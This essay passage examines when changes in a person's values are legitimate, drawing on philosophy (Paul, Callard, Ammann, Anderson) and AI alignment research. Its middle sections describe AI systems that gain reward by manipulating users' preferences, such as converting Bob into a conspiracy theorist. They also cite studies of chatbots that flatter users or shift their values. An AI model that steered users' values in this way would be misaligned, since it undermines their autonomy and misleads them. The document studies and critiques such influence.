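Dana's new standard may be her own and still be worse than the one it replaced. Testing for reflective endorsement addresses this possibility more directly than testing for autonomy, because the result depends on whether she would judge the change to be good. Reflective endorsement is approval of a value or a change after considering it with relevant information and without pressure. Under this test, the change is legitimate if Dana would approve of it under those conditions and corrupt if she wouldn't.

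The test is hard to apply because Dana has changed. Careful reflection might have led Dana to one answer before the step counter and a different one three years later, so anyone who uses the test has to decide which answer counts.

### Whose approval counts

Whether the man who gave up paddling with friends for the treadmill endorses the change depends entirely on whether he judges it by his old standards, which favour paddling, or his new ones, which favour the treadmill.

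If the earlier man is the judge, the change was corrupt. A good reason to choose him is that the tracker has not yet influenced him, so his answer can't be a product of the change. But he has never lived by a step count. The same rule also gives no answer for Marcus, who had no earlier standard.

If the later man is the judge, the change was legitimate. Unlike the earlier man, he has lived both ways, but he has also spent a year with a device that taught him to like the result.

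Requiring both the earlier and the later man to approve a change protects whichever standard he holds when somebody first applies the rule. The rule blocks the switch to the treadmill, because the earlier man objects. But if he has already switched when the rule is introduced, it blocks him from going back, because he now loves the treadmill and objects to leaving it.

A compromise would give each of them some say. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) summarises the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's proposal that people whose values change should choose by a weighted combination of the values of their past, present and expected future selves. In the paddling example, the treadmill wins if the later man's values get more than about 35% of the weight, and someone still has to decide whether that is too much.

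The remaining option is to consult an idealised version of the man, who knows all the relevant facts, is calm, and can vividly imagine both kinds of Saturday. He is the most attractive judge because he lacks the faults of the other two, but he is hypothetical, so nobody can ask him.

### Transformative experience and aspiration

The philosopher L. A. Paul, in *Transformative Experience* (2014), explains why a person may be badly placed to judge a change before going through it. People usually make a big decision by imagining how much they would like each outcome. Paul argues that this method fails for some experiences. An experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches someone something she could only learn by having it, as a first taste of durian does. It is personally transformative if it changes what she cares about. Becoming a parent can be both. A childless woman can't know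 what having her own child will be like, and if she has one, she may judge the result by preferences she does not have now.

Asking parents is of limited help, because they answer with the preferences that parenthood gave them. Paul suggests that a person can instead choose parenthood because she wants to find out what the new life and preferences would be like.

Wearing a tracker is much less strange than having a child, but a woman who now loves long dinners may still find it hard to imagine what it would be like to enjoy a life in which steps matter more. She pictures the dinners she would miss and feels the loss as she would feel it today. Her disapproval is partly a forecast, and it may be wrong. The prospective parent also knows that she is about to make a life-changing choice, while someone buying a step counter probably thinks she is buying a gadget. She can't choose new values for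 the sake of discovering what they are like if she doesn't know that the step counter could change hers.

Agnes Callard replies to Paul in *Aspiration* (2018). She thinks it is misleading to picture such a change as a leap from one set of values to another, because people often work towards new values over years. Her example is a student who takes a music class to learn to love classical music. The student may have to bribe herself with a treat to stay attentive through a symphony, but she already senses something in the music worth hearing and expects to understand it better later. Callard calls this kind of reason proleptic, meaning that a person acts on it in anticipation of a value she only partly grasps. She contrasts aspiration with ambition, in which people pursue something whose value they think they already understand.

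A person's earlier and later selves conflict less as judges when she aspired to the change. Her earlier self does not defend her present standard against the later one, because she already thinks it falls short and wants to improve it. Nguyen seems to have come to jazz this way, trusting that there was something to hear in it before he could hear what his friend heard.

A metric can help someone aspire. A woman who dislikes exercise but hopes to become a person who enjoys it might use a step count to keep going until she does, much as the music student uses her treat. It is harder to aspire to the metric itself. The music student believes that she has more to learn about what makes a symphony good, whereas a woman whose goal is 10,000 steps already knows exactly what would count as reaching it. In Callard's terms, her pursuit of the number is closer to ambition. If she discovered that she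 loved swimming but her tracker couldn't log it, she would be delighted if she had aspired to enjoy exercise, but would feel that she had wasted the afternoon if she was attached to the count.

The treadmill convert was not aspiring to anything, since he came to care more about steps without setting out to or trying to learn anything. Aspiration would not have guaranteed a good result either, because people can also work patiently at learning to love a cult's teachings. Callard's account gives a good reason not to let the earlier self veto every change, but it leaves open which later selves deserve trust.

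### A formal model of changing preferences

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have to choose among judges in practice, because they must specify what a system should maximise. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what happens under each choice. They start with the Markov decision process, a standard model in which a system takes a series of actions, each action may change the state of the world, and a fixed reward function scores every step. They add a person whose preferences can change.

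At step $t$, the world is in state $s_t$, the person is in a "cognitive state" $\theta_t$, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the system takes action $a_t$. A transition function $\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$ gives the probability of each next state of the world and of the person. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, $R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$, which measures how good a step is as judged by a person in that state. The function also applies to steps that occur while the person is in a different state, so the model can represent what someone now thinks of a life they would enjoy only after changing.

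In their main example, an AI system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing at each step. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his ordinary state. Ordinary Bob gives 10 points to a step in which the system does nothing and −100 to one in which it shows him conspiracy theories. As a conspiracy theorist, he gives 100 points to a step in which it shows him more. The table applies three scoring rules to two steps, starting with ordinary Bob. In the formulas, $r_t(\theta)$ is the score that someone in state $\theta$ gives to step $t$, and $H$ is the number of steps.

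| Whose preferences count | Score for $H$ steps | Leave Bob alone twice | Show him conspiracies twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | $\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} r_t(\theta_0)$ | 20 | −200 |
| Current at each step | $\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} r_t(\theta_t)$ | 20 | 0 |
| Final | $\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} r_t(\theta_H)$ | 20 | 200 |

Under the final-preference rule, the system does best by converting Bob, because the converted Bob then judges its work. Even with a single step, converting him scores 100 points instead of 10. Under the current-preference rule, the system loses 100 points on the first step and regains them on the second, so manipulation isn't worthwhile over two steps. Over three steps it is, scoring 100 points compared with 30 without it. Carroll and colleagues think that recommendation systems trained to maximise clicks come close to the current-preference rule, since each click reflects what the user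 wants at that moment. They compare the final-preference rule to the common practice of training chatbots on people's ratings of finished answers, which can reward flattery.

The initial-preference rule protects ordinary Bob. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, the rule rewards the system for keeping him one and for drawing him back if he recovers. The rule can even lead people to abandon the preferences it is based on. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although being one won't make him happy. A system that follows this ambition will urge him to write, and will keep urging him after he becomes a poet and hates it.

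Suppose a tired woman is scrolling on her couch and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she rates being nudged at −100 points and being left in peace at 10. After exercising, she feels energetic and rates being nudged at 100. The initial-preference rule forbids the nudge, although many people would think it harmless or even kind. The final-preference rule allows it, but following that rule also led to Bob becoming a conspiracy theorist.

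Her numbers and the possible changes between her states are the same as Bob's, so any rule based only on these must treat the two cases alike. Most people would probably want to protect Bob, and many would permit the nudge, though some would say that the trainer should leave the tired woman alone. Those who treat the cases differently must be relying on something else, perhaps a belief that conspiracy theories are false or that people judge their own lives better when they are rested and active. This is the paper's strongest result against settling the matter by endorsement, because it shows that knowing what every version of a person would approve of may not be enough.

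Carroll and colleagues also tested a version of unanimity. A policy $\pi$, meaning a plan for what the system does in each situation, is "unambiguously desirable" if everyone the person could become expects it to turn out at least as well as doing nothing:

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta \in \Theta$$

Here $\Theta$ is the set of cognitive states the person could reach, $EU_\theta(\pi)$ is the total score that someone in state $\theta$ expects from the policy, and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of inaction. In both examples only inaction passes, so the condition would protect Bob but also leave the woman on her couch. The paper compares eight rules and finds that each either rewards some objectionable influence or is too cautious to be useful. Its deliberately simple examples prove that the rules can fail but don't show how often they do.

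Later work has mostly added further conditions. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) defines reflective endorsement by the person's final preferences. A course of events passes if, looking back, the person would not much prefer some readily available alternative. The treadmill convert passes this test easily, so the paper adds separate limits, including one on how far a system may move someone's preferences from where they would otherwise have gone, and a ban on making the person's factual beliefs less accurate.

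The limit on factual error would help Bob, but not the treadmill convert, who believes nothing false. The limit on influence might rule out his conversion, but only because it was large, and learning to love jazz can be a large change too. Kanwal and Tran accept that the right comparison depends on the setting. In education, for example, it might be what a human tutor would have done. They also say that their conditions reflect choices about values that others could make differently.

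Tomašev and colleagues examined the opposite danger, in which an AI assistant holds its user to his old values. In their model, the assistant keeps a picture of what the user values and pulls him towards it with strength $\alpha$, while updating the picture at rate $\lambda$. The user is trying to adapt to a changing society. If we leave out social influence, their equations imply that he lags behind a steady change $1 + \alpha/\lambda$ times as far as he would without the assistant. With a pull of 0.4 and an updating rate of 0.1, he lags five times as far. The model contains no data about real users. It also assumes that some set of values suits each society best, so it can't help to decide whether a new standard is better. But it does show that always deferring to the earlier self has a drawback even when nobody is manipulating anyone.

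### Asking people which changes are gains in wisdom

In all these models, people's approval is taken as given. The Meaning Alignment Institute, a research group, has tried to collect it. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) asked a sample of 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation, what a chatbot should consider when it answers a difficult question. Each participant chose one of three questions, from a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose son refused to do his homework, and someone asking what weapons the January 6 rioters had used.

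GPT-4 interviewed each participant and turned the answers into a "values card", a short list of things the person pays attention to when choosing well. The researchers wanted something more specific than a word like "honesty", which might mean careful phrasing to one person and speaking from the heart to another. About 97% of participants got a card, including some who began with a slogan.

Klingefjord and colleagues call value A wiser than value B in a given context if someone who learns to choose by A no longer needs B there, for instance because A clarifies what was really important about B, or balances it against other things that matter. Each participant then read three stories, written by GPT-4, about a fictional person who moved from one value to another, and said whether that person had become wiser. Where most said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new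 one. They call the resulting map a moral graph.

The finished graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small loop. One arrow led from giving people a bulleted list of different viewpoints to helping them put their own understanding into words. When the researchers showed participants where their own value had ended up, next to one that others had judged wiser and one they had judged less wise, 89% thought its position was fair, and 89.1% felt that the process had represented them well.

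This approach avoids one weakness of asking the convert, since the judges had not gone through the change they were judging. The definition of "wiser" also requires more than approval, because the new value must take care of whatever made the old one important. The treadmill convert would have trouble meeting that requirement. His step count leaves out his friends' company, so it neither clarifies what was good about that company nor balances it against exercise.

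The results are weaker evidence about the changes themselves. Participants judged stories that the researchers had GPT-4 write to make each move seem a plausible gain in wisdom. A skilled writer could probably make the switch to the treadmill sound wise too, by describing a man who finally takes his health seriously. To check for this, researchers could write a story for each direction of every move and see whether people still preferred the same direction. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story may sway people, and suggest using real accounts of how people's values changed. The high approval of the graph shows that participants found the process fair, but a process that people find fair can still produce mistaken results. The sample was also entirely American.

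Being interviewed may also change the values that the interview is meant to record. Participants said they left with a better idea of what mattered to them. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) treats this as normal, arguing that people rarely have preferences ready in new situations and instead form them by reflecting. So it matters who guides the reflection. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) report changes in moral values that outlast the conversation.

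*Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports a temporary shift towards more personal priorities. Its participants wrote advice about three dilemmas and answered a questionnaire about their values each time. Some talked with a language model about the second dilemma, and everyone wrote about the third without AI. The two studies differ on how long such effects last, but if either is right, a chatbot that asks people to endorse a change may influence their answer.

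The same institute and many co-authors developed the idea further in *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which argues that AI systems and institutions should use "thick models of value". These models record why people care about something as well as what they prefer. A list of preferences looks the same whether someone puts her career before her relationships out of ambition or because of social pressure. A thick model should distinguish a change the person would endorse on reflection from one caused by pressure, manipulation or drift. The paper applies the idea to schools, where political pressure to raise test scores can leave parents and voters with no way to express a shared wish for creative or well-rounded citizens.

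Edelman and colleagues also criticise the usual way of idealising preferences, which is to ask what people would want with full information. Somebody has to decide what counts as full information, and that decision depends on views about human flourishing that the preferences do not contain. They acknowledge that their own alternative is still mostly theoretical. It will also need an account of which reasons for a change are good, so it may shift the disagreement to those reasons more than resolve it.

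### What approval is worth as evidence

Some of a convert's approval may come simply from having chosen, which is one reason to discount it. Kanwal and Tran review psychological research in which people valued an option more after choosing it and valued the rejected option less. This happened most often when their original preferences were weak or uncertain. Marcus had no firm preference to begin with, so he seems especially likely to be pleased with whatever he picks.

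Disapproval after a change is more informative than approval. Suppose, for illustration, that 95% of people approve afterwards of changes that were good for them, and 90% approve of changes that were bad. If half of all changes are good, a person's approval raises the chance that her change was good from 50% to only about 51%, while her disapproval lowers it to 33%. The more reliably a process wins people over, the stronger the evidence when someone who has been through it objects. David Sedaris wondered at people who let a Fitbit run their lives while he was one of them, so his testimony against his step count is better evidence than a contented user's testimony for hers.

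Earlier disapproval is weak for a different reason, which is that the person doesn't know enough about the change. He can learn some of what it will involve. If someone had shown the treadmill convert his whole future, including which friends would stop calling, his objection would have carried more weight than a vague dislike of gyms. But Paul's argument suggests that this information will never be complete, because knowing what will happen is different from knowing what it will be like.

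*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) concludes that when people's moral judgements shift, an AI system's response should depend on why they shifted. A later judgement deserves more weight if it reflects deliberation. If people have not yet formed their views, it makes sense to keep asking them. The reason for a change also matters when comparing a person's earlier and later selves, since neither has authority simply because it came earlier or later.

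Idealisation was supposed to correct both weaknesses. Philosophers have described an ideal observer who is impartial and knows everything relevant, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed consulting what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were the people they wished to be. Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone could reach such a state, or that researchers could work out its verdicts from real people's biased answers.

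Even perfect idealisation might not produce one answer. If the later paddler values steps only because he thinks they will make him healthy, he may return to his friends once he knows every fact about exercise, friendship and his own enjoyment. But if he now values steps for themselves, no fact about health would prove him wrong, and he and his earlier self can still disagree when both know all the facts. They will also wish for different characters, because each forms that wish with the values he already has. Imagining both lives vividly might settle the disagreement, but his preferences may depend on whether he imagines the treadmill or the river first.

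A change can be legitimate without the earlier self's approval. Requiring that approval would rule out most education and anything people come to love unexpectedly. The later self's approval is not sufficient, as Bob's case shows. It isn't necessary either, because a man who now lives for his step count may regret the years he spent learning to enjoy poetry, and his regret would be better evidence about the step count's effect on him than about the value of poetry. We can still presume that a change harmed a person if she rejects it when she has the facts, nobody is pressing her, and no later conversion explains the rejection.

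Approval from both selves is much stronger evidence than approval from one. Suppose that before buying her tracker Dana had seen what the next three years would involve, including the dinners, and had wanted it, and that she later spent a month without the tracker, listened to her friends, and still preferred her new life. She would have no complaint on her own behalf under either standard, and it would be difficult for anyone else to make one for her. This is about as close as endorsement comes to being sufficient to show that a change is legitimate. It covers only her own interests, so her friends could still object that the change harmed them. Both selves might also share a mistaken belief that Dana absorbed long before the tracker, such as the belief that a day without visible achievement is wasted.

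The moral graph adds a useful test for the many cases in which nobody asked the earlier self. A person who approves of her new standard should be able to explain what the old one was for, and either how the new one serves that purpose or why the purpose is worth giving up. Nguyen could presumably do this for the music he liked before jazz. The treadmill convert can say that he sees less of his friends and no longer minds, but that describes the change without explaining what his old standard was for.

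## Testing a change by the process that produced it

Under a test of procedural legitimacy, a change in values is acceptable if it came about in the right way, whatever the new values are. The test needs only the history of the change. The treadmill convert's earlier and later selves disagree about his Saturdays, but they would probably agree that he bought a tracker, watched the number for a year and came to care more about it.

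Nora Ammann (2023), in *1. Premise one*, begins her case for such a test by arguing that human values can genuinely change. She writes about AI safety but takes the word "legitimacy" from political philosophy, where it describes the procedures of political institutions, so a legitimate government can still pass bad laws. Ammann finds it confusing to ask whether a change of values was good in itself, because the change also alters the values people would use to answer, but they can still ask how it happened. She considers self-determination, meaning how far the person directed the change, and course correction, meaning whether the person could slow, stop or redirect it while it was under way. Both come in degrees, and she offers them as a starting point for a fuller account.

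### Three ways of coming to love jazz

Ammann imagines a man, Daniel, who goes to a jazz concert with a friend and sleeps through part of it. He suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening closely and going to more concerts, and eventually he loves jazz as his friend does. This is aspiration, in which a person works towards a value he only partly grasps. Elsa also comes to love jazz, but in a cult that venerates it and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members feel the same way. She may have freely chosen to attend the first few meetings.

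Both of them end up loving jazz, so anyone who thinks that only Elsa was wronged must be objecting to how she came to love it, not to the love itself.

Finley starts with no opinion about jazz. A video platform's recommender system offers Finley many videos about it, and a few weeks later Finley is obsessed, going to concerts and reading books about jazz. Ammann finds this case mixed. Finley never set out to appreciate jazz, the company chose the videos mostly for its own profit, and such platforms can encourage compulsive viewing, which makes it harder to stop and think. On the other hand, nobody threatened or drugged Finley, who could have closed the app at any time. Finley also had to do some things deliberately, such as buying the concert tickets.

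The treadmill convert is closest to Finley. He could have taken his tracker off at any time, but he didn't know that his standard was changing, so he had no reason to. Daniel knew what he was attempting and could tell after a month whether the music still bored him. Course correction should therefore include a way to notice a change as well as a way to reverse it. For a tracker, this could be simple. On the day she bought hers, Dana could have written down what she hoped to get from it, then reread the note every few months.

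This test overlaps with the test of autonomy, but it is easier to apply from outside, because whether a person had a way out and what she would have lost by leaving are mostly matters of fact. To judge autonomy, Christman asks the hypothetical question of whether she would have resisted a desire if she had watched it develop.

Some good changes require people to make it hard to turn back for a while. A drinker checks into a clinic and hands over her car keys so that she can't easily leave on the third day. Ammann accepts that people can benefit from committing themselves like this. Such a change can pass her test if we look at the whole process, because the drinker, unlike Elsa, agreed to the commitment and knew how long it would last.

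### Why blocking a change can also be wrong

In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, the workshop version of her argument, Ammann asks that AI systems neither cause illegitimate changes in values "nor forestall legitimate cases of value change". She disagrees that worries about cults make it safest to keep everybody's values as they are.

Her main example is a society that stops people like Daniel from taking up pursuits that might change them. Such a society would be authoritarian even if it never altered anyone's values, because it would subject people to arbitrary power and prevent them from shaping their own lives. She also borrows John Stuart Mill's argument that people have often been wrong about what is right or valuable, so they should keep some room to revise their present views while acting on them. This argument applies to metrics because a metric reflects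 what someone thought important and could measure when they chose it.

These arguments apply to obstruction and not to every failure to help. A town without a jazz club has not wronged Daniel.

An institution that sets an explicit target can obstruct change without meaning to. Ammann starts from Nguyen's theory of value collapse, in which explicit values narrow people's attention. She adds "error metabolism", a term she takes from the philosopher William Wimsatt for the ability to notice mistakes and learn from them. People rarely describe what they value perfectly at the first attempt, so they need to see where the description fails.

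In her hiring example, a manager who reads applications herself may be struck by someone who meets few of the firm's written criteria, and realise that the firm has been looking for the wrong things. Software that ranks applicants by those criteria is more likely than the manager to pass over that person, and the firm then learns nothing from the application.

Suppose the software picks 20 of 200 applicants for interview. A year later the people hired are doing well, which seems to confirm the criteria, but the firm has no information about the other 180. It could also interview five randomly chosen rejected applicants each year. If two of the five often turned out to be excellent, the criteria would be missing many good applicants. The firm could keep its target and still find out what was wrong with it. Ammann allows for repairs like this. She claims only that explicit values tend to weaken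 people's ability to detect errors, and she supports the claim with examples, not measurements.

### Whether final values should ever change

One objection to this approach is that people should never want their final values to change. Final values are the things someone wants for their own sake, and instrumental values are the things she wants because they lead to something else. On this view, if she wants something for its own sake, she should also want to go on wanting it, and apparent cases of legitimate change are only changes in means. Daniel, for example, always valued beauty and has found a new source of it. People who take this view admit that most of us can't clearly separate our final values from our instrumental ones, but they think we should work out which are which and protect the final ones.

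Ammann could reply that people have no such finished list to protect. In her account, human values are often uncertain, incomplete and open-ended, and they develop over a lifetime. Redescribing Daniel's case works only because "beauty" is so general. A value that general could lead him to jazz, opera or mathematics, and we would still need to distinguish good ways of being led from bad ones.

The rule could also protect the wrong values. An academic who has come to care about citations might sincerely put them on his list of final values. If he refused ever to reconsider the list, he would make the capture permanent. People who hold that final values are fixed usually add that some of those values concern how all the others should develop. This already means judging changes by the process that produced them, so the remaining disagreement is whether anything should be exempt from that test.

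A mother has good reason to refuse a drug that would make her indifferent to her child, even if someone offers it politely. A process test permits her refusal, because self-determination includes deciding not to change.

### How evaluators protect a metric from challenge

Dana can stop using her step counter, but a teacher can't opt out of a national test. In institutions, correcting course depends on whether people can challenge the measure, and Dahler-Larsen explains why this is often difficult. Evaluators open a practice to question by announcing that they will measure its quality and that it may have to change. For this to work, their measure must be less open to question than the practice. He calls this difference the contestability differential.

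He compares evaluation to turning a screw. If the screw is firmly fixed and the person holding the screwdriver has no footing, the person will turn instead of the screw. Evaluators get their footing from people's faith in data, their institution's reputation or the power to impose the measure anyway. Sometimes they can't get it, as with royal families, which tradition protects so well that nobody evaluates them. In other cases, people come to think that an evaluation's indicators are corrupt or that politicians have steered it, and the evaluation becomes more contested than the thing it was meant to judge.

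Dahler-Larsen describes a conference at which a university lecturer harshly criticised a new system for scoring researchers by their publications. The presenter replied that scores correlated strongly with researchers' general reputations, so good researchers had nothing to fear. His reply implied that a researcher who complained might not be a good one. A critic who wants to avoid that suspicion has to earn a high score first, and by then he has less reason to attack the system.

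Dahler-Larsen does not want to get rid of the differential. If surgeons could suspend a death count whenever it made them look bad, patients would lose a useful protection. "Everything can be contested, but not much at the same time," he writes, and he wants whatever people take for granted to stay provisional. He says he can't be much more precise, but his idea suggests four questions to ask about any metric.

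| | Dana's step counter | *U.S. News* law school ranking | Danish publication points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose it? | Dana, although the maker decided what counts as a step | A magazine | The system's designers, with academic committees grading the publications |
| Who can contest it? | Dana can ignore the count but can't change how it works | Deans can complain or withhold data, and the magazine revised its formula in 2023 | Researchers, at the risk of looking like poor scorers |
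| Can people drop it? | Yes, on any day | A school can't, because the magazine also ranks schools that withdraw | Not easily, because research money depends on it |
| Is any judgement independent of it? | How she feels, and what her friends say | The opinions of people who have worked with graduates, although some firms hire by rank | Peer review, although the points have changed how editors use it |

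Judged by these questions, Dana's tracker is the least worrying of the three cases and the Danish system is probably the most worrying. But the questions measure only risk, and can't show whether anyone's standard has changed. Dana's standard has changed a great deal despite the lower risk, while many deans still loathe the ranking, which suggests that they haven't adopted its standard.

Who chose a metric matters partly because it affects how people use the metric afterwards. In the accounting experiments, people who had chosen a strategy were less likely to mistake its measure for the goal. It also matters what people are allowed to contest. Dahler-Larsen followed Danish secondary-school teachers as they discussed student satisfaction surveys. The teachers asked whether the results were valid, whether it was fair to compare schools in richer and poorer districts, whether the surveys helped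 anyone, and whether teachers should have helped plan them. A discussion like this can correct a metric only if someone with the power to change it has to respond.

An institution can make a metric easier to drop by giving it an end date, so that its supporters have to argue for renewing it. But an end date will do little good if by then no one judges independently of the metric. For example, people who have come to judge schools only by their scores will use those scores to decide whether to keep the metric.

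### Challenge by the people affected

Elizabeth Anderson, whose argument about markets appeared earlier, also has a theory of why challenges improve moral standards. Her main case is the abolition of slavery. In *The Social Epistemology of Morality*, Anderson (2013) asks how we can know that people learned something when they turned against slavery, "without begging the question in favor of our current beliefs". Literate scholars face the same difficulty when they judge the effects of literacy. Anderson proposes looking at how people changed their minds.

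Elizabeth Anderson argues in the Prindle Institute's 2018 interview *Learning from History with Elizabeth Anderson* that powerful people who work out moral rules alone tend to favour their own interests without noticing. Careful reasoning doesn't reliably prevent this. The French philosopher Nicolas de Condorcet, who wrote against slavery in 1781, thought women should have equal rights immediately, but he proposed a gradual emancipation that would have kept most slaves in slavery for decades, partly to save their owners from ruin. Conscience isn't reliable either. University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up* recounts Anderson's example of John Newton, a deeply religious slave trader who had no scruples about his work. He came to view it with horror only later in life, when abolitionists had begun to challenge the trade seriously.

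According to Anderson, such biases are corrected by contention, in which people challenge the rules that govern them through argument, lawsuits, protest or revolution. Slaves also did it by escaping. Slaveholders claimed that their slaves were better off than wage workers in the North. But as Anderson points out in the Prindle Institute interview, slaves kept fleeing north, while no stream of free workers went south and asked to be enslaved. This evidence counts against the slaveholders' claim without relying on modern opinions about slavery, because it shows what people did when they could choose.

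Contention continued after emancipation, as Haiti, Jamaica and the United States experimented with systems of free labour (Anderson 2014, *The Quest for Free Labor*). In all three, freed people disputed the terms of their work and ended up with more freedom than many white abolitionists would have given them on principle. They helped decide what "free labour" meant and demanded that others respect it.

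Anderson compares contention to blinding in medical trials. Neither guarantees a true result, but each removes a known source of bias, so conclusions that have been through either deserve more confidence.

Disputes over metrics matter far less than slavery, but here too the people who choose a metric often don't have to live under it. A school authority that followed her model would treat a new test as an experiment, ask pupils and teachers how it was affecting them, and watch what they did. If good teachers kept moving to untested year groups, that would be evidence against the test even if they never complained. The town of Asnières-sur-Seine did some of this when it involved parents in designing its fine for lateness.

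Anderson draws large conclusions from a few histories, and she chose cases that most people already regard as progress. Mass protest has served bad causes too. Some of those whom a rule affects can't protest, including animals, infants and people not yet born. The laws that now protect animals exist because others argued on their behalf. Contention is therefore a good way to correct standards when the people affected can speak and act, but it can't be the only way.

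### Recommenders and chatbots

Correcting course is harder when the system that measures people also adapts to them. A weather forecast doesn't change the weather, but a recommender's predictions decide what people see, which can change what they want. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a review of research on predictions that affect what they predict, explains that a powerful firm has two ways to do well. It can forecast people's behaviour more accurately, or it can steer their behaviour. In symbols, the average error of a predictor $f$ is

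$$\text{Error}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(f)}\,[\ell(f; z)]$$

Here $z$ is what a person does, $\ell(f; z)$ is how far off the predictor $f$ was, and $\mathcal{D}(f)$ describes how people behave when the firm uses $f$. In ordinary forecasting $\mathcal{D}$ doesn't depend on $f$, so the firm can reduce its error only by predicting better. When $\mathcal{D}$ does depend on $f$, the firm can also reduce its error by changing how people behave.

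Suppose Finley at first chooses jazz videos half the time, so a system that always predicts jazz is right half the time. If its recommendations raise Finley's share of jazz to 90%, the same prediction will be right 90% of the time, although the system contains no more information about Finley than before.

Ammann infers that recommenders tend to make people's values simpler and easier to predict. This is plausible but far from certain. A system trained only to win the next click isn't rewarded for making anyone predictable in the long run, and clickbait may win the click while making the person's later choices more erratic. She accepts that the pressure towards predictability comes partly from how firms make money. Finley has little say in which way the system pushes.

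Conversations with a chatbot seem to leave people more in control, since they can ask questions and disagree. *Deflecting the Value Compass*, an experiment from September 2026, tested whether such conversations still shift people's priorities. It involved no metric, so it is evidence about AI influence in general, not about value capture. Two hundred American adults advised on three real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city, and rated their values after each. Before writing about the second dilemma, 150 of them talked about it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while the other 50 read a fixed AI-written text about it. The researchers had told the chatbots to help people think without recommending anything or promoting any values.

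People who had talked with a chatbot gave more weight to personal interests, relative to social ones, than the readers did. The difference was 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale, or about a third to a half of a standard deviation. After the third dilemma, which everyone handled without AI, the differences were close to zero. The session typically took about half an hour, so the effect had mostly gone within minutes.

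A shift this short looks like a change in what people had in mind, not in their standards. The people who chatted also spent a few minutes longer on the dilemma, so extra thinking may explain some of it. But the result is still a problem for the process test. The chatbots pressured no one and left the decision to the participants, but the participants' priorities still moved in a common direction. How much people liked the chatbot did not predict how far their priorities moved. So the absence of pressure is not enough to show that people are directing a change themselves. The experiment did not test the effects of consulting a chatbot every day.

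Evidence from everyday use gives another reason not to rely on users' approval. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic, where two of the four researchers work. They looked for conversations that might distort a user's beliefs, replace her value judgements or lead her to act against her values. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, a risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received higher approval than average. Some people later regretted sending messages the chatbot had written for them, with comments such as "it wasn't me". The study mostly measured risk rather than harm, because a single conversation seldom shows what happened to a person's values.

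### Fair processes with bad results

Suppose a town spends a year debating how to judge its schools. Parents, teachers and pupils all take part and see the research. They decide to use reading scores alone, with a review after three years. Two years later, the pupils read well but hate books.

Whether this counts as a mistake under a process test depends on the kind of procedure involved. *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* (2023) adapts a distinction from the political philosopher John Rawls. Having one child cut a cake and the other choose a piece reliably produces equal shares. A criminal trial is likely to reach the right verdict but can fail. A fair lottery has no right winner apart from whoever the draw selects. If a change of standards is like a lottery, the town can't have been wrong, but if it is like a trial, the town may have followed a good procedure and still reached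 a bad result.

The philosopher Philip Kitcher comes close to the lottery view. *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* reads him as holding that a change is progress if it would survive repeated discussion among everyone affected, provided they are well informed and sympathetic and treat one another as equals. This gives him a partial answer to the town's case, because the pupils can complain at the review, and if the town then drops the policy, adopting it was never progress.

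But the pupils may not complain, because if they have never enjoyed a book, they may not know what they are missing. The policy will then survive because it has been so thorough. Kitcher recommends that societies regularly review some of their restrictions even when nobody objects. The paper replies that a pure procedure gives no reason to do so, because without a complaint there is no problem for it to address. The trial view does give a reason, since people may have overlooked something. It also fits better with Ammann's distinction between whether a change is legitimate and whether it is good. The town's new standard is legitimate in her sense but still bad for its pupils. Outsiders may argue with the town, but they would need a further reason to take over its schools.

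### Forced changes that people later welcome

Suppose Elsa leaves the cult and finds that she still loves jazz. The cult wronged her, but it doesn't follow that she should give up the music. *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* points out that rejecting a standard merely because it had a bad origin is a fallacy. The origin does give her a reason to re-examine her love of jazz. She could listen to other music, talk to people who never joined the cult, and stop playing jazz for a few months. If she still loves it after that, a second process, much more like Daniel's, has given her a good claim to her standard.

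Her later approval doesn't excuse the cult. If it did, anyone could force a change on people and wait for their thanks, as William Temple hoped to do with four-year-olds in workhouses. For the same reason, an employer who makes staff wear trackers isn't excused if some of them discover that they love walking.

Changes in children's values are harder to judge, because adults inevitably shape those values before children can direct the process. Ammann says her account still has to deal with parenting and education. A reasonable extension would let adults steer on a child's behalf as long as they hand over control as she grows up. Parents could make a seven-year-old practise the piano if they let her quit at fifteen. They would fail the test if they raised her to feel worthless whenever she wasn't practising, even if they told her she was free to stop.

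### When the standards for a fair process change

Condorcet planned the emancipation of enslaved people without giving them a say in the plan. Most people would now call that unfair, so the standard for a good process has itself changed. Metrics can change it too. Suppose a ministry has to prove that it consults the public, so it starts counting its public meetings. After some years, its officials may sincerely believe that a policy with 40 meetings has more public support than one with ten, regardless of what people said at the meetings.

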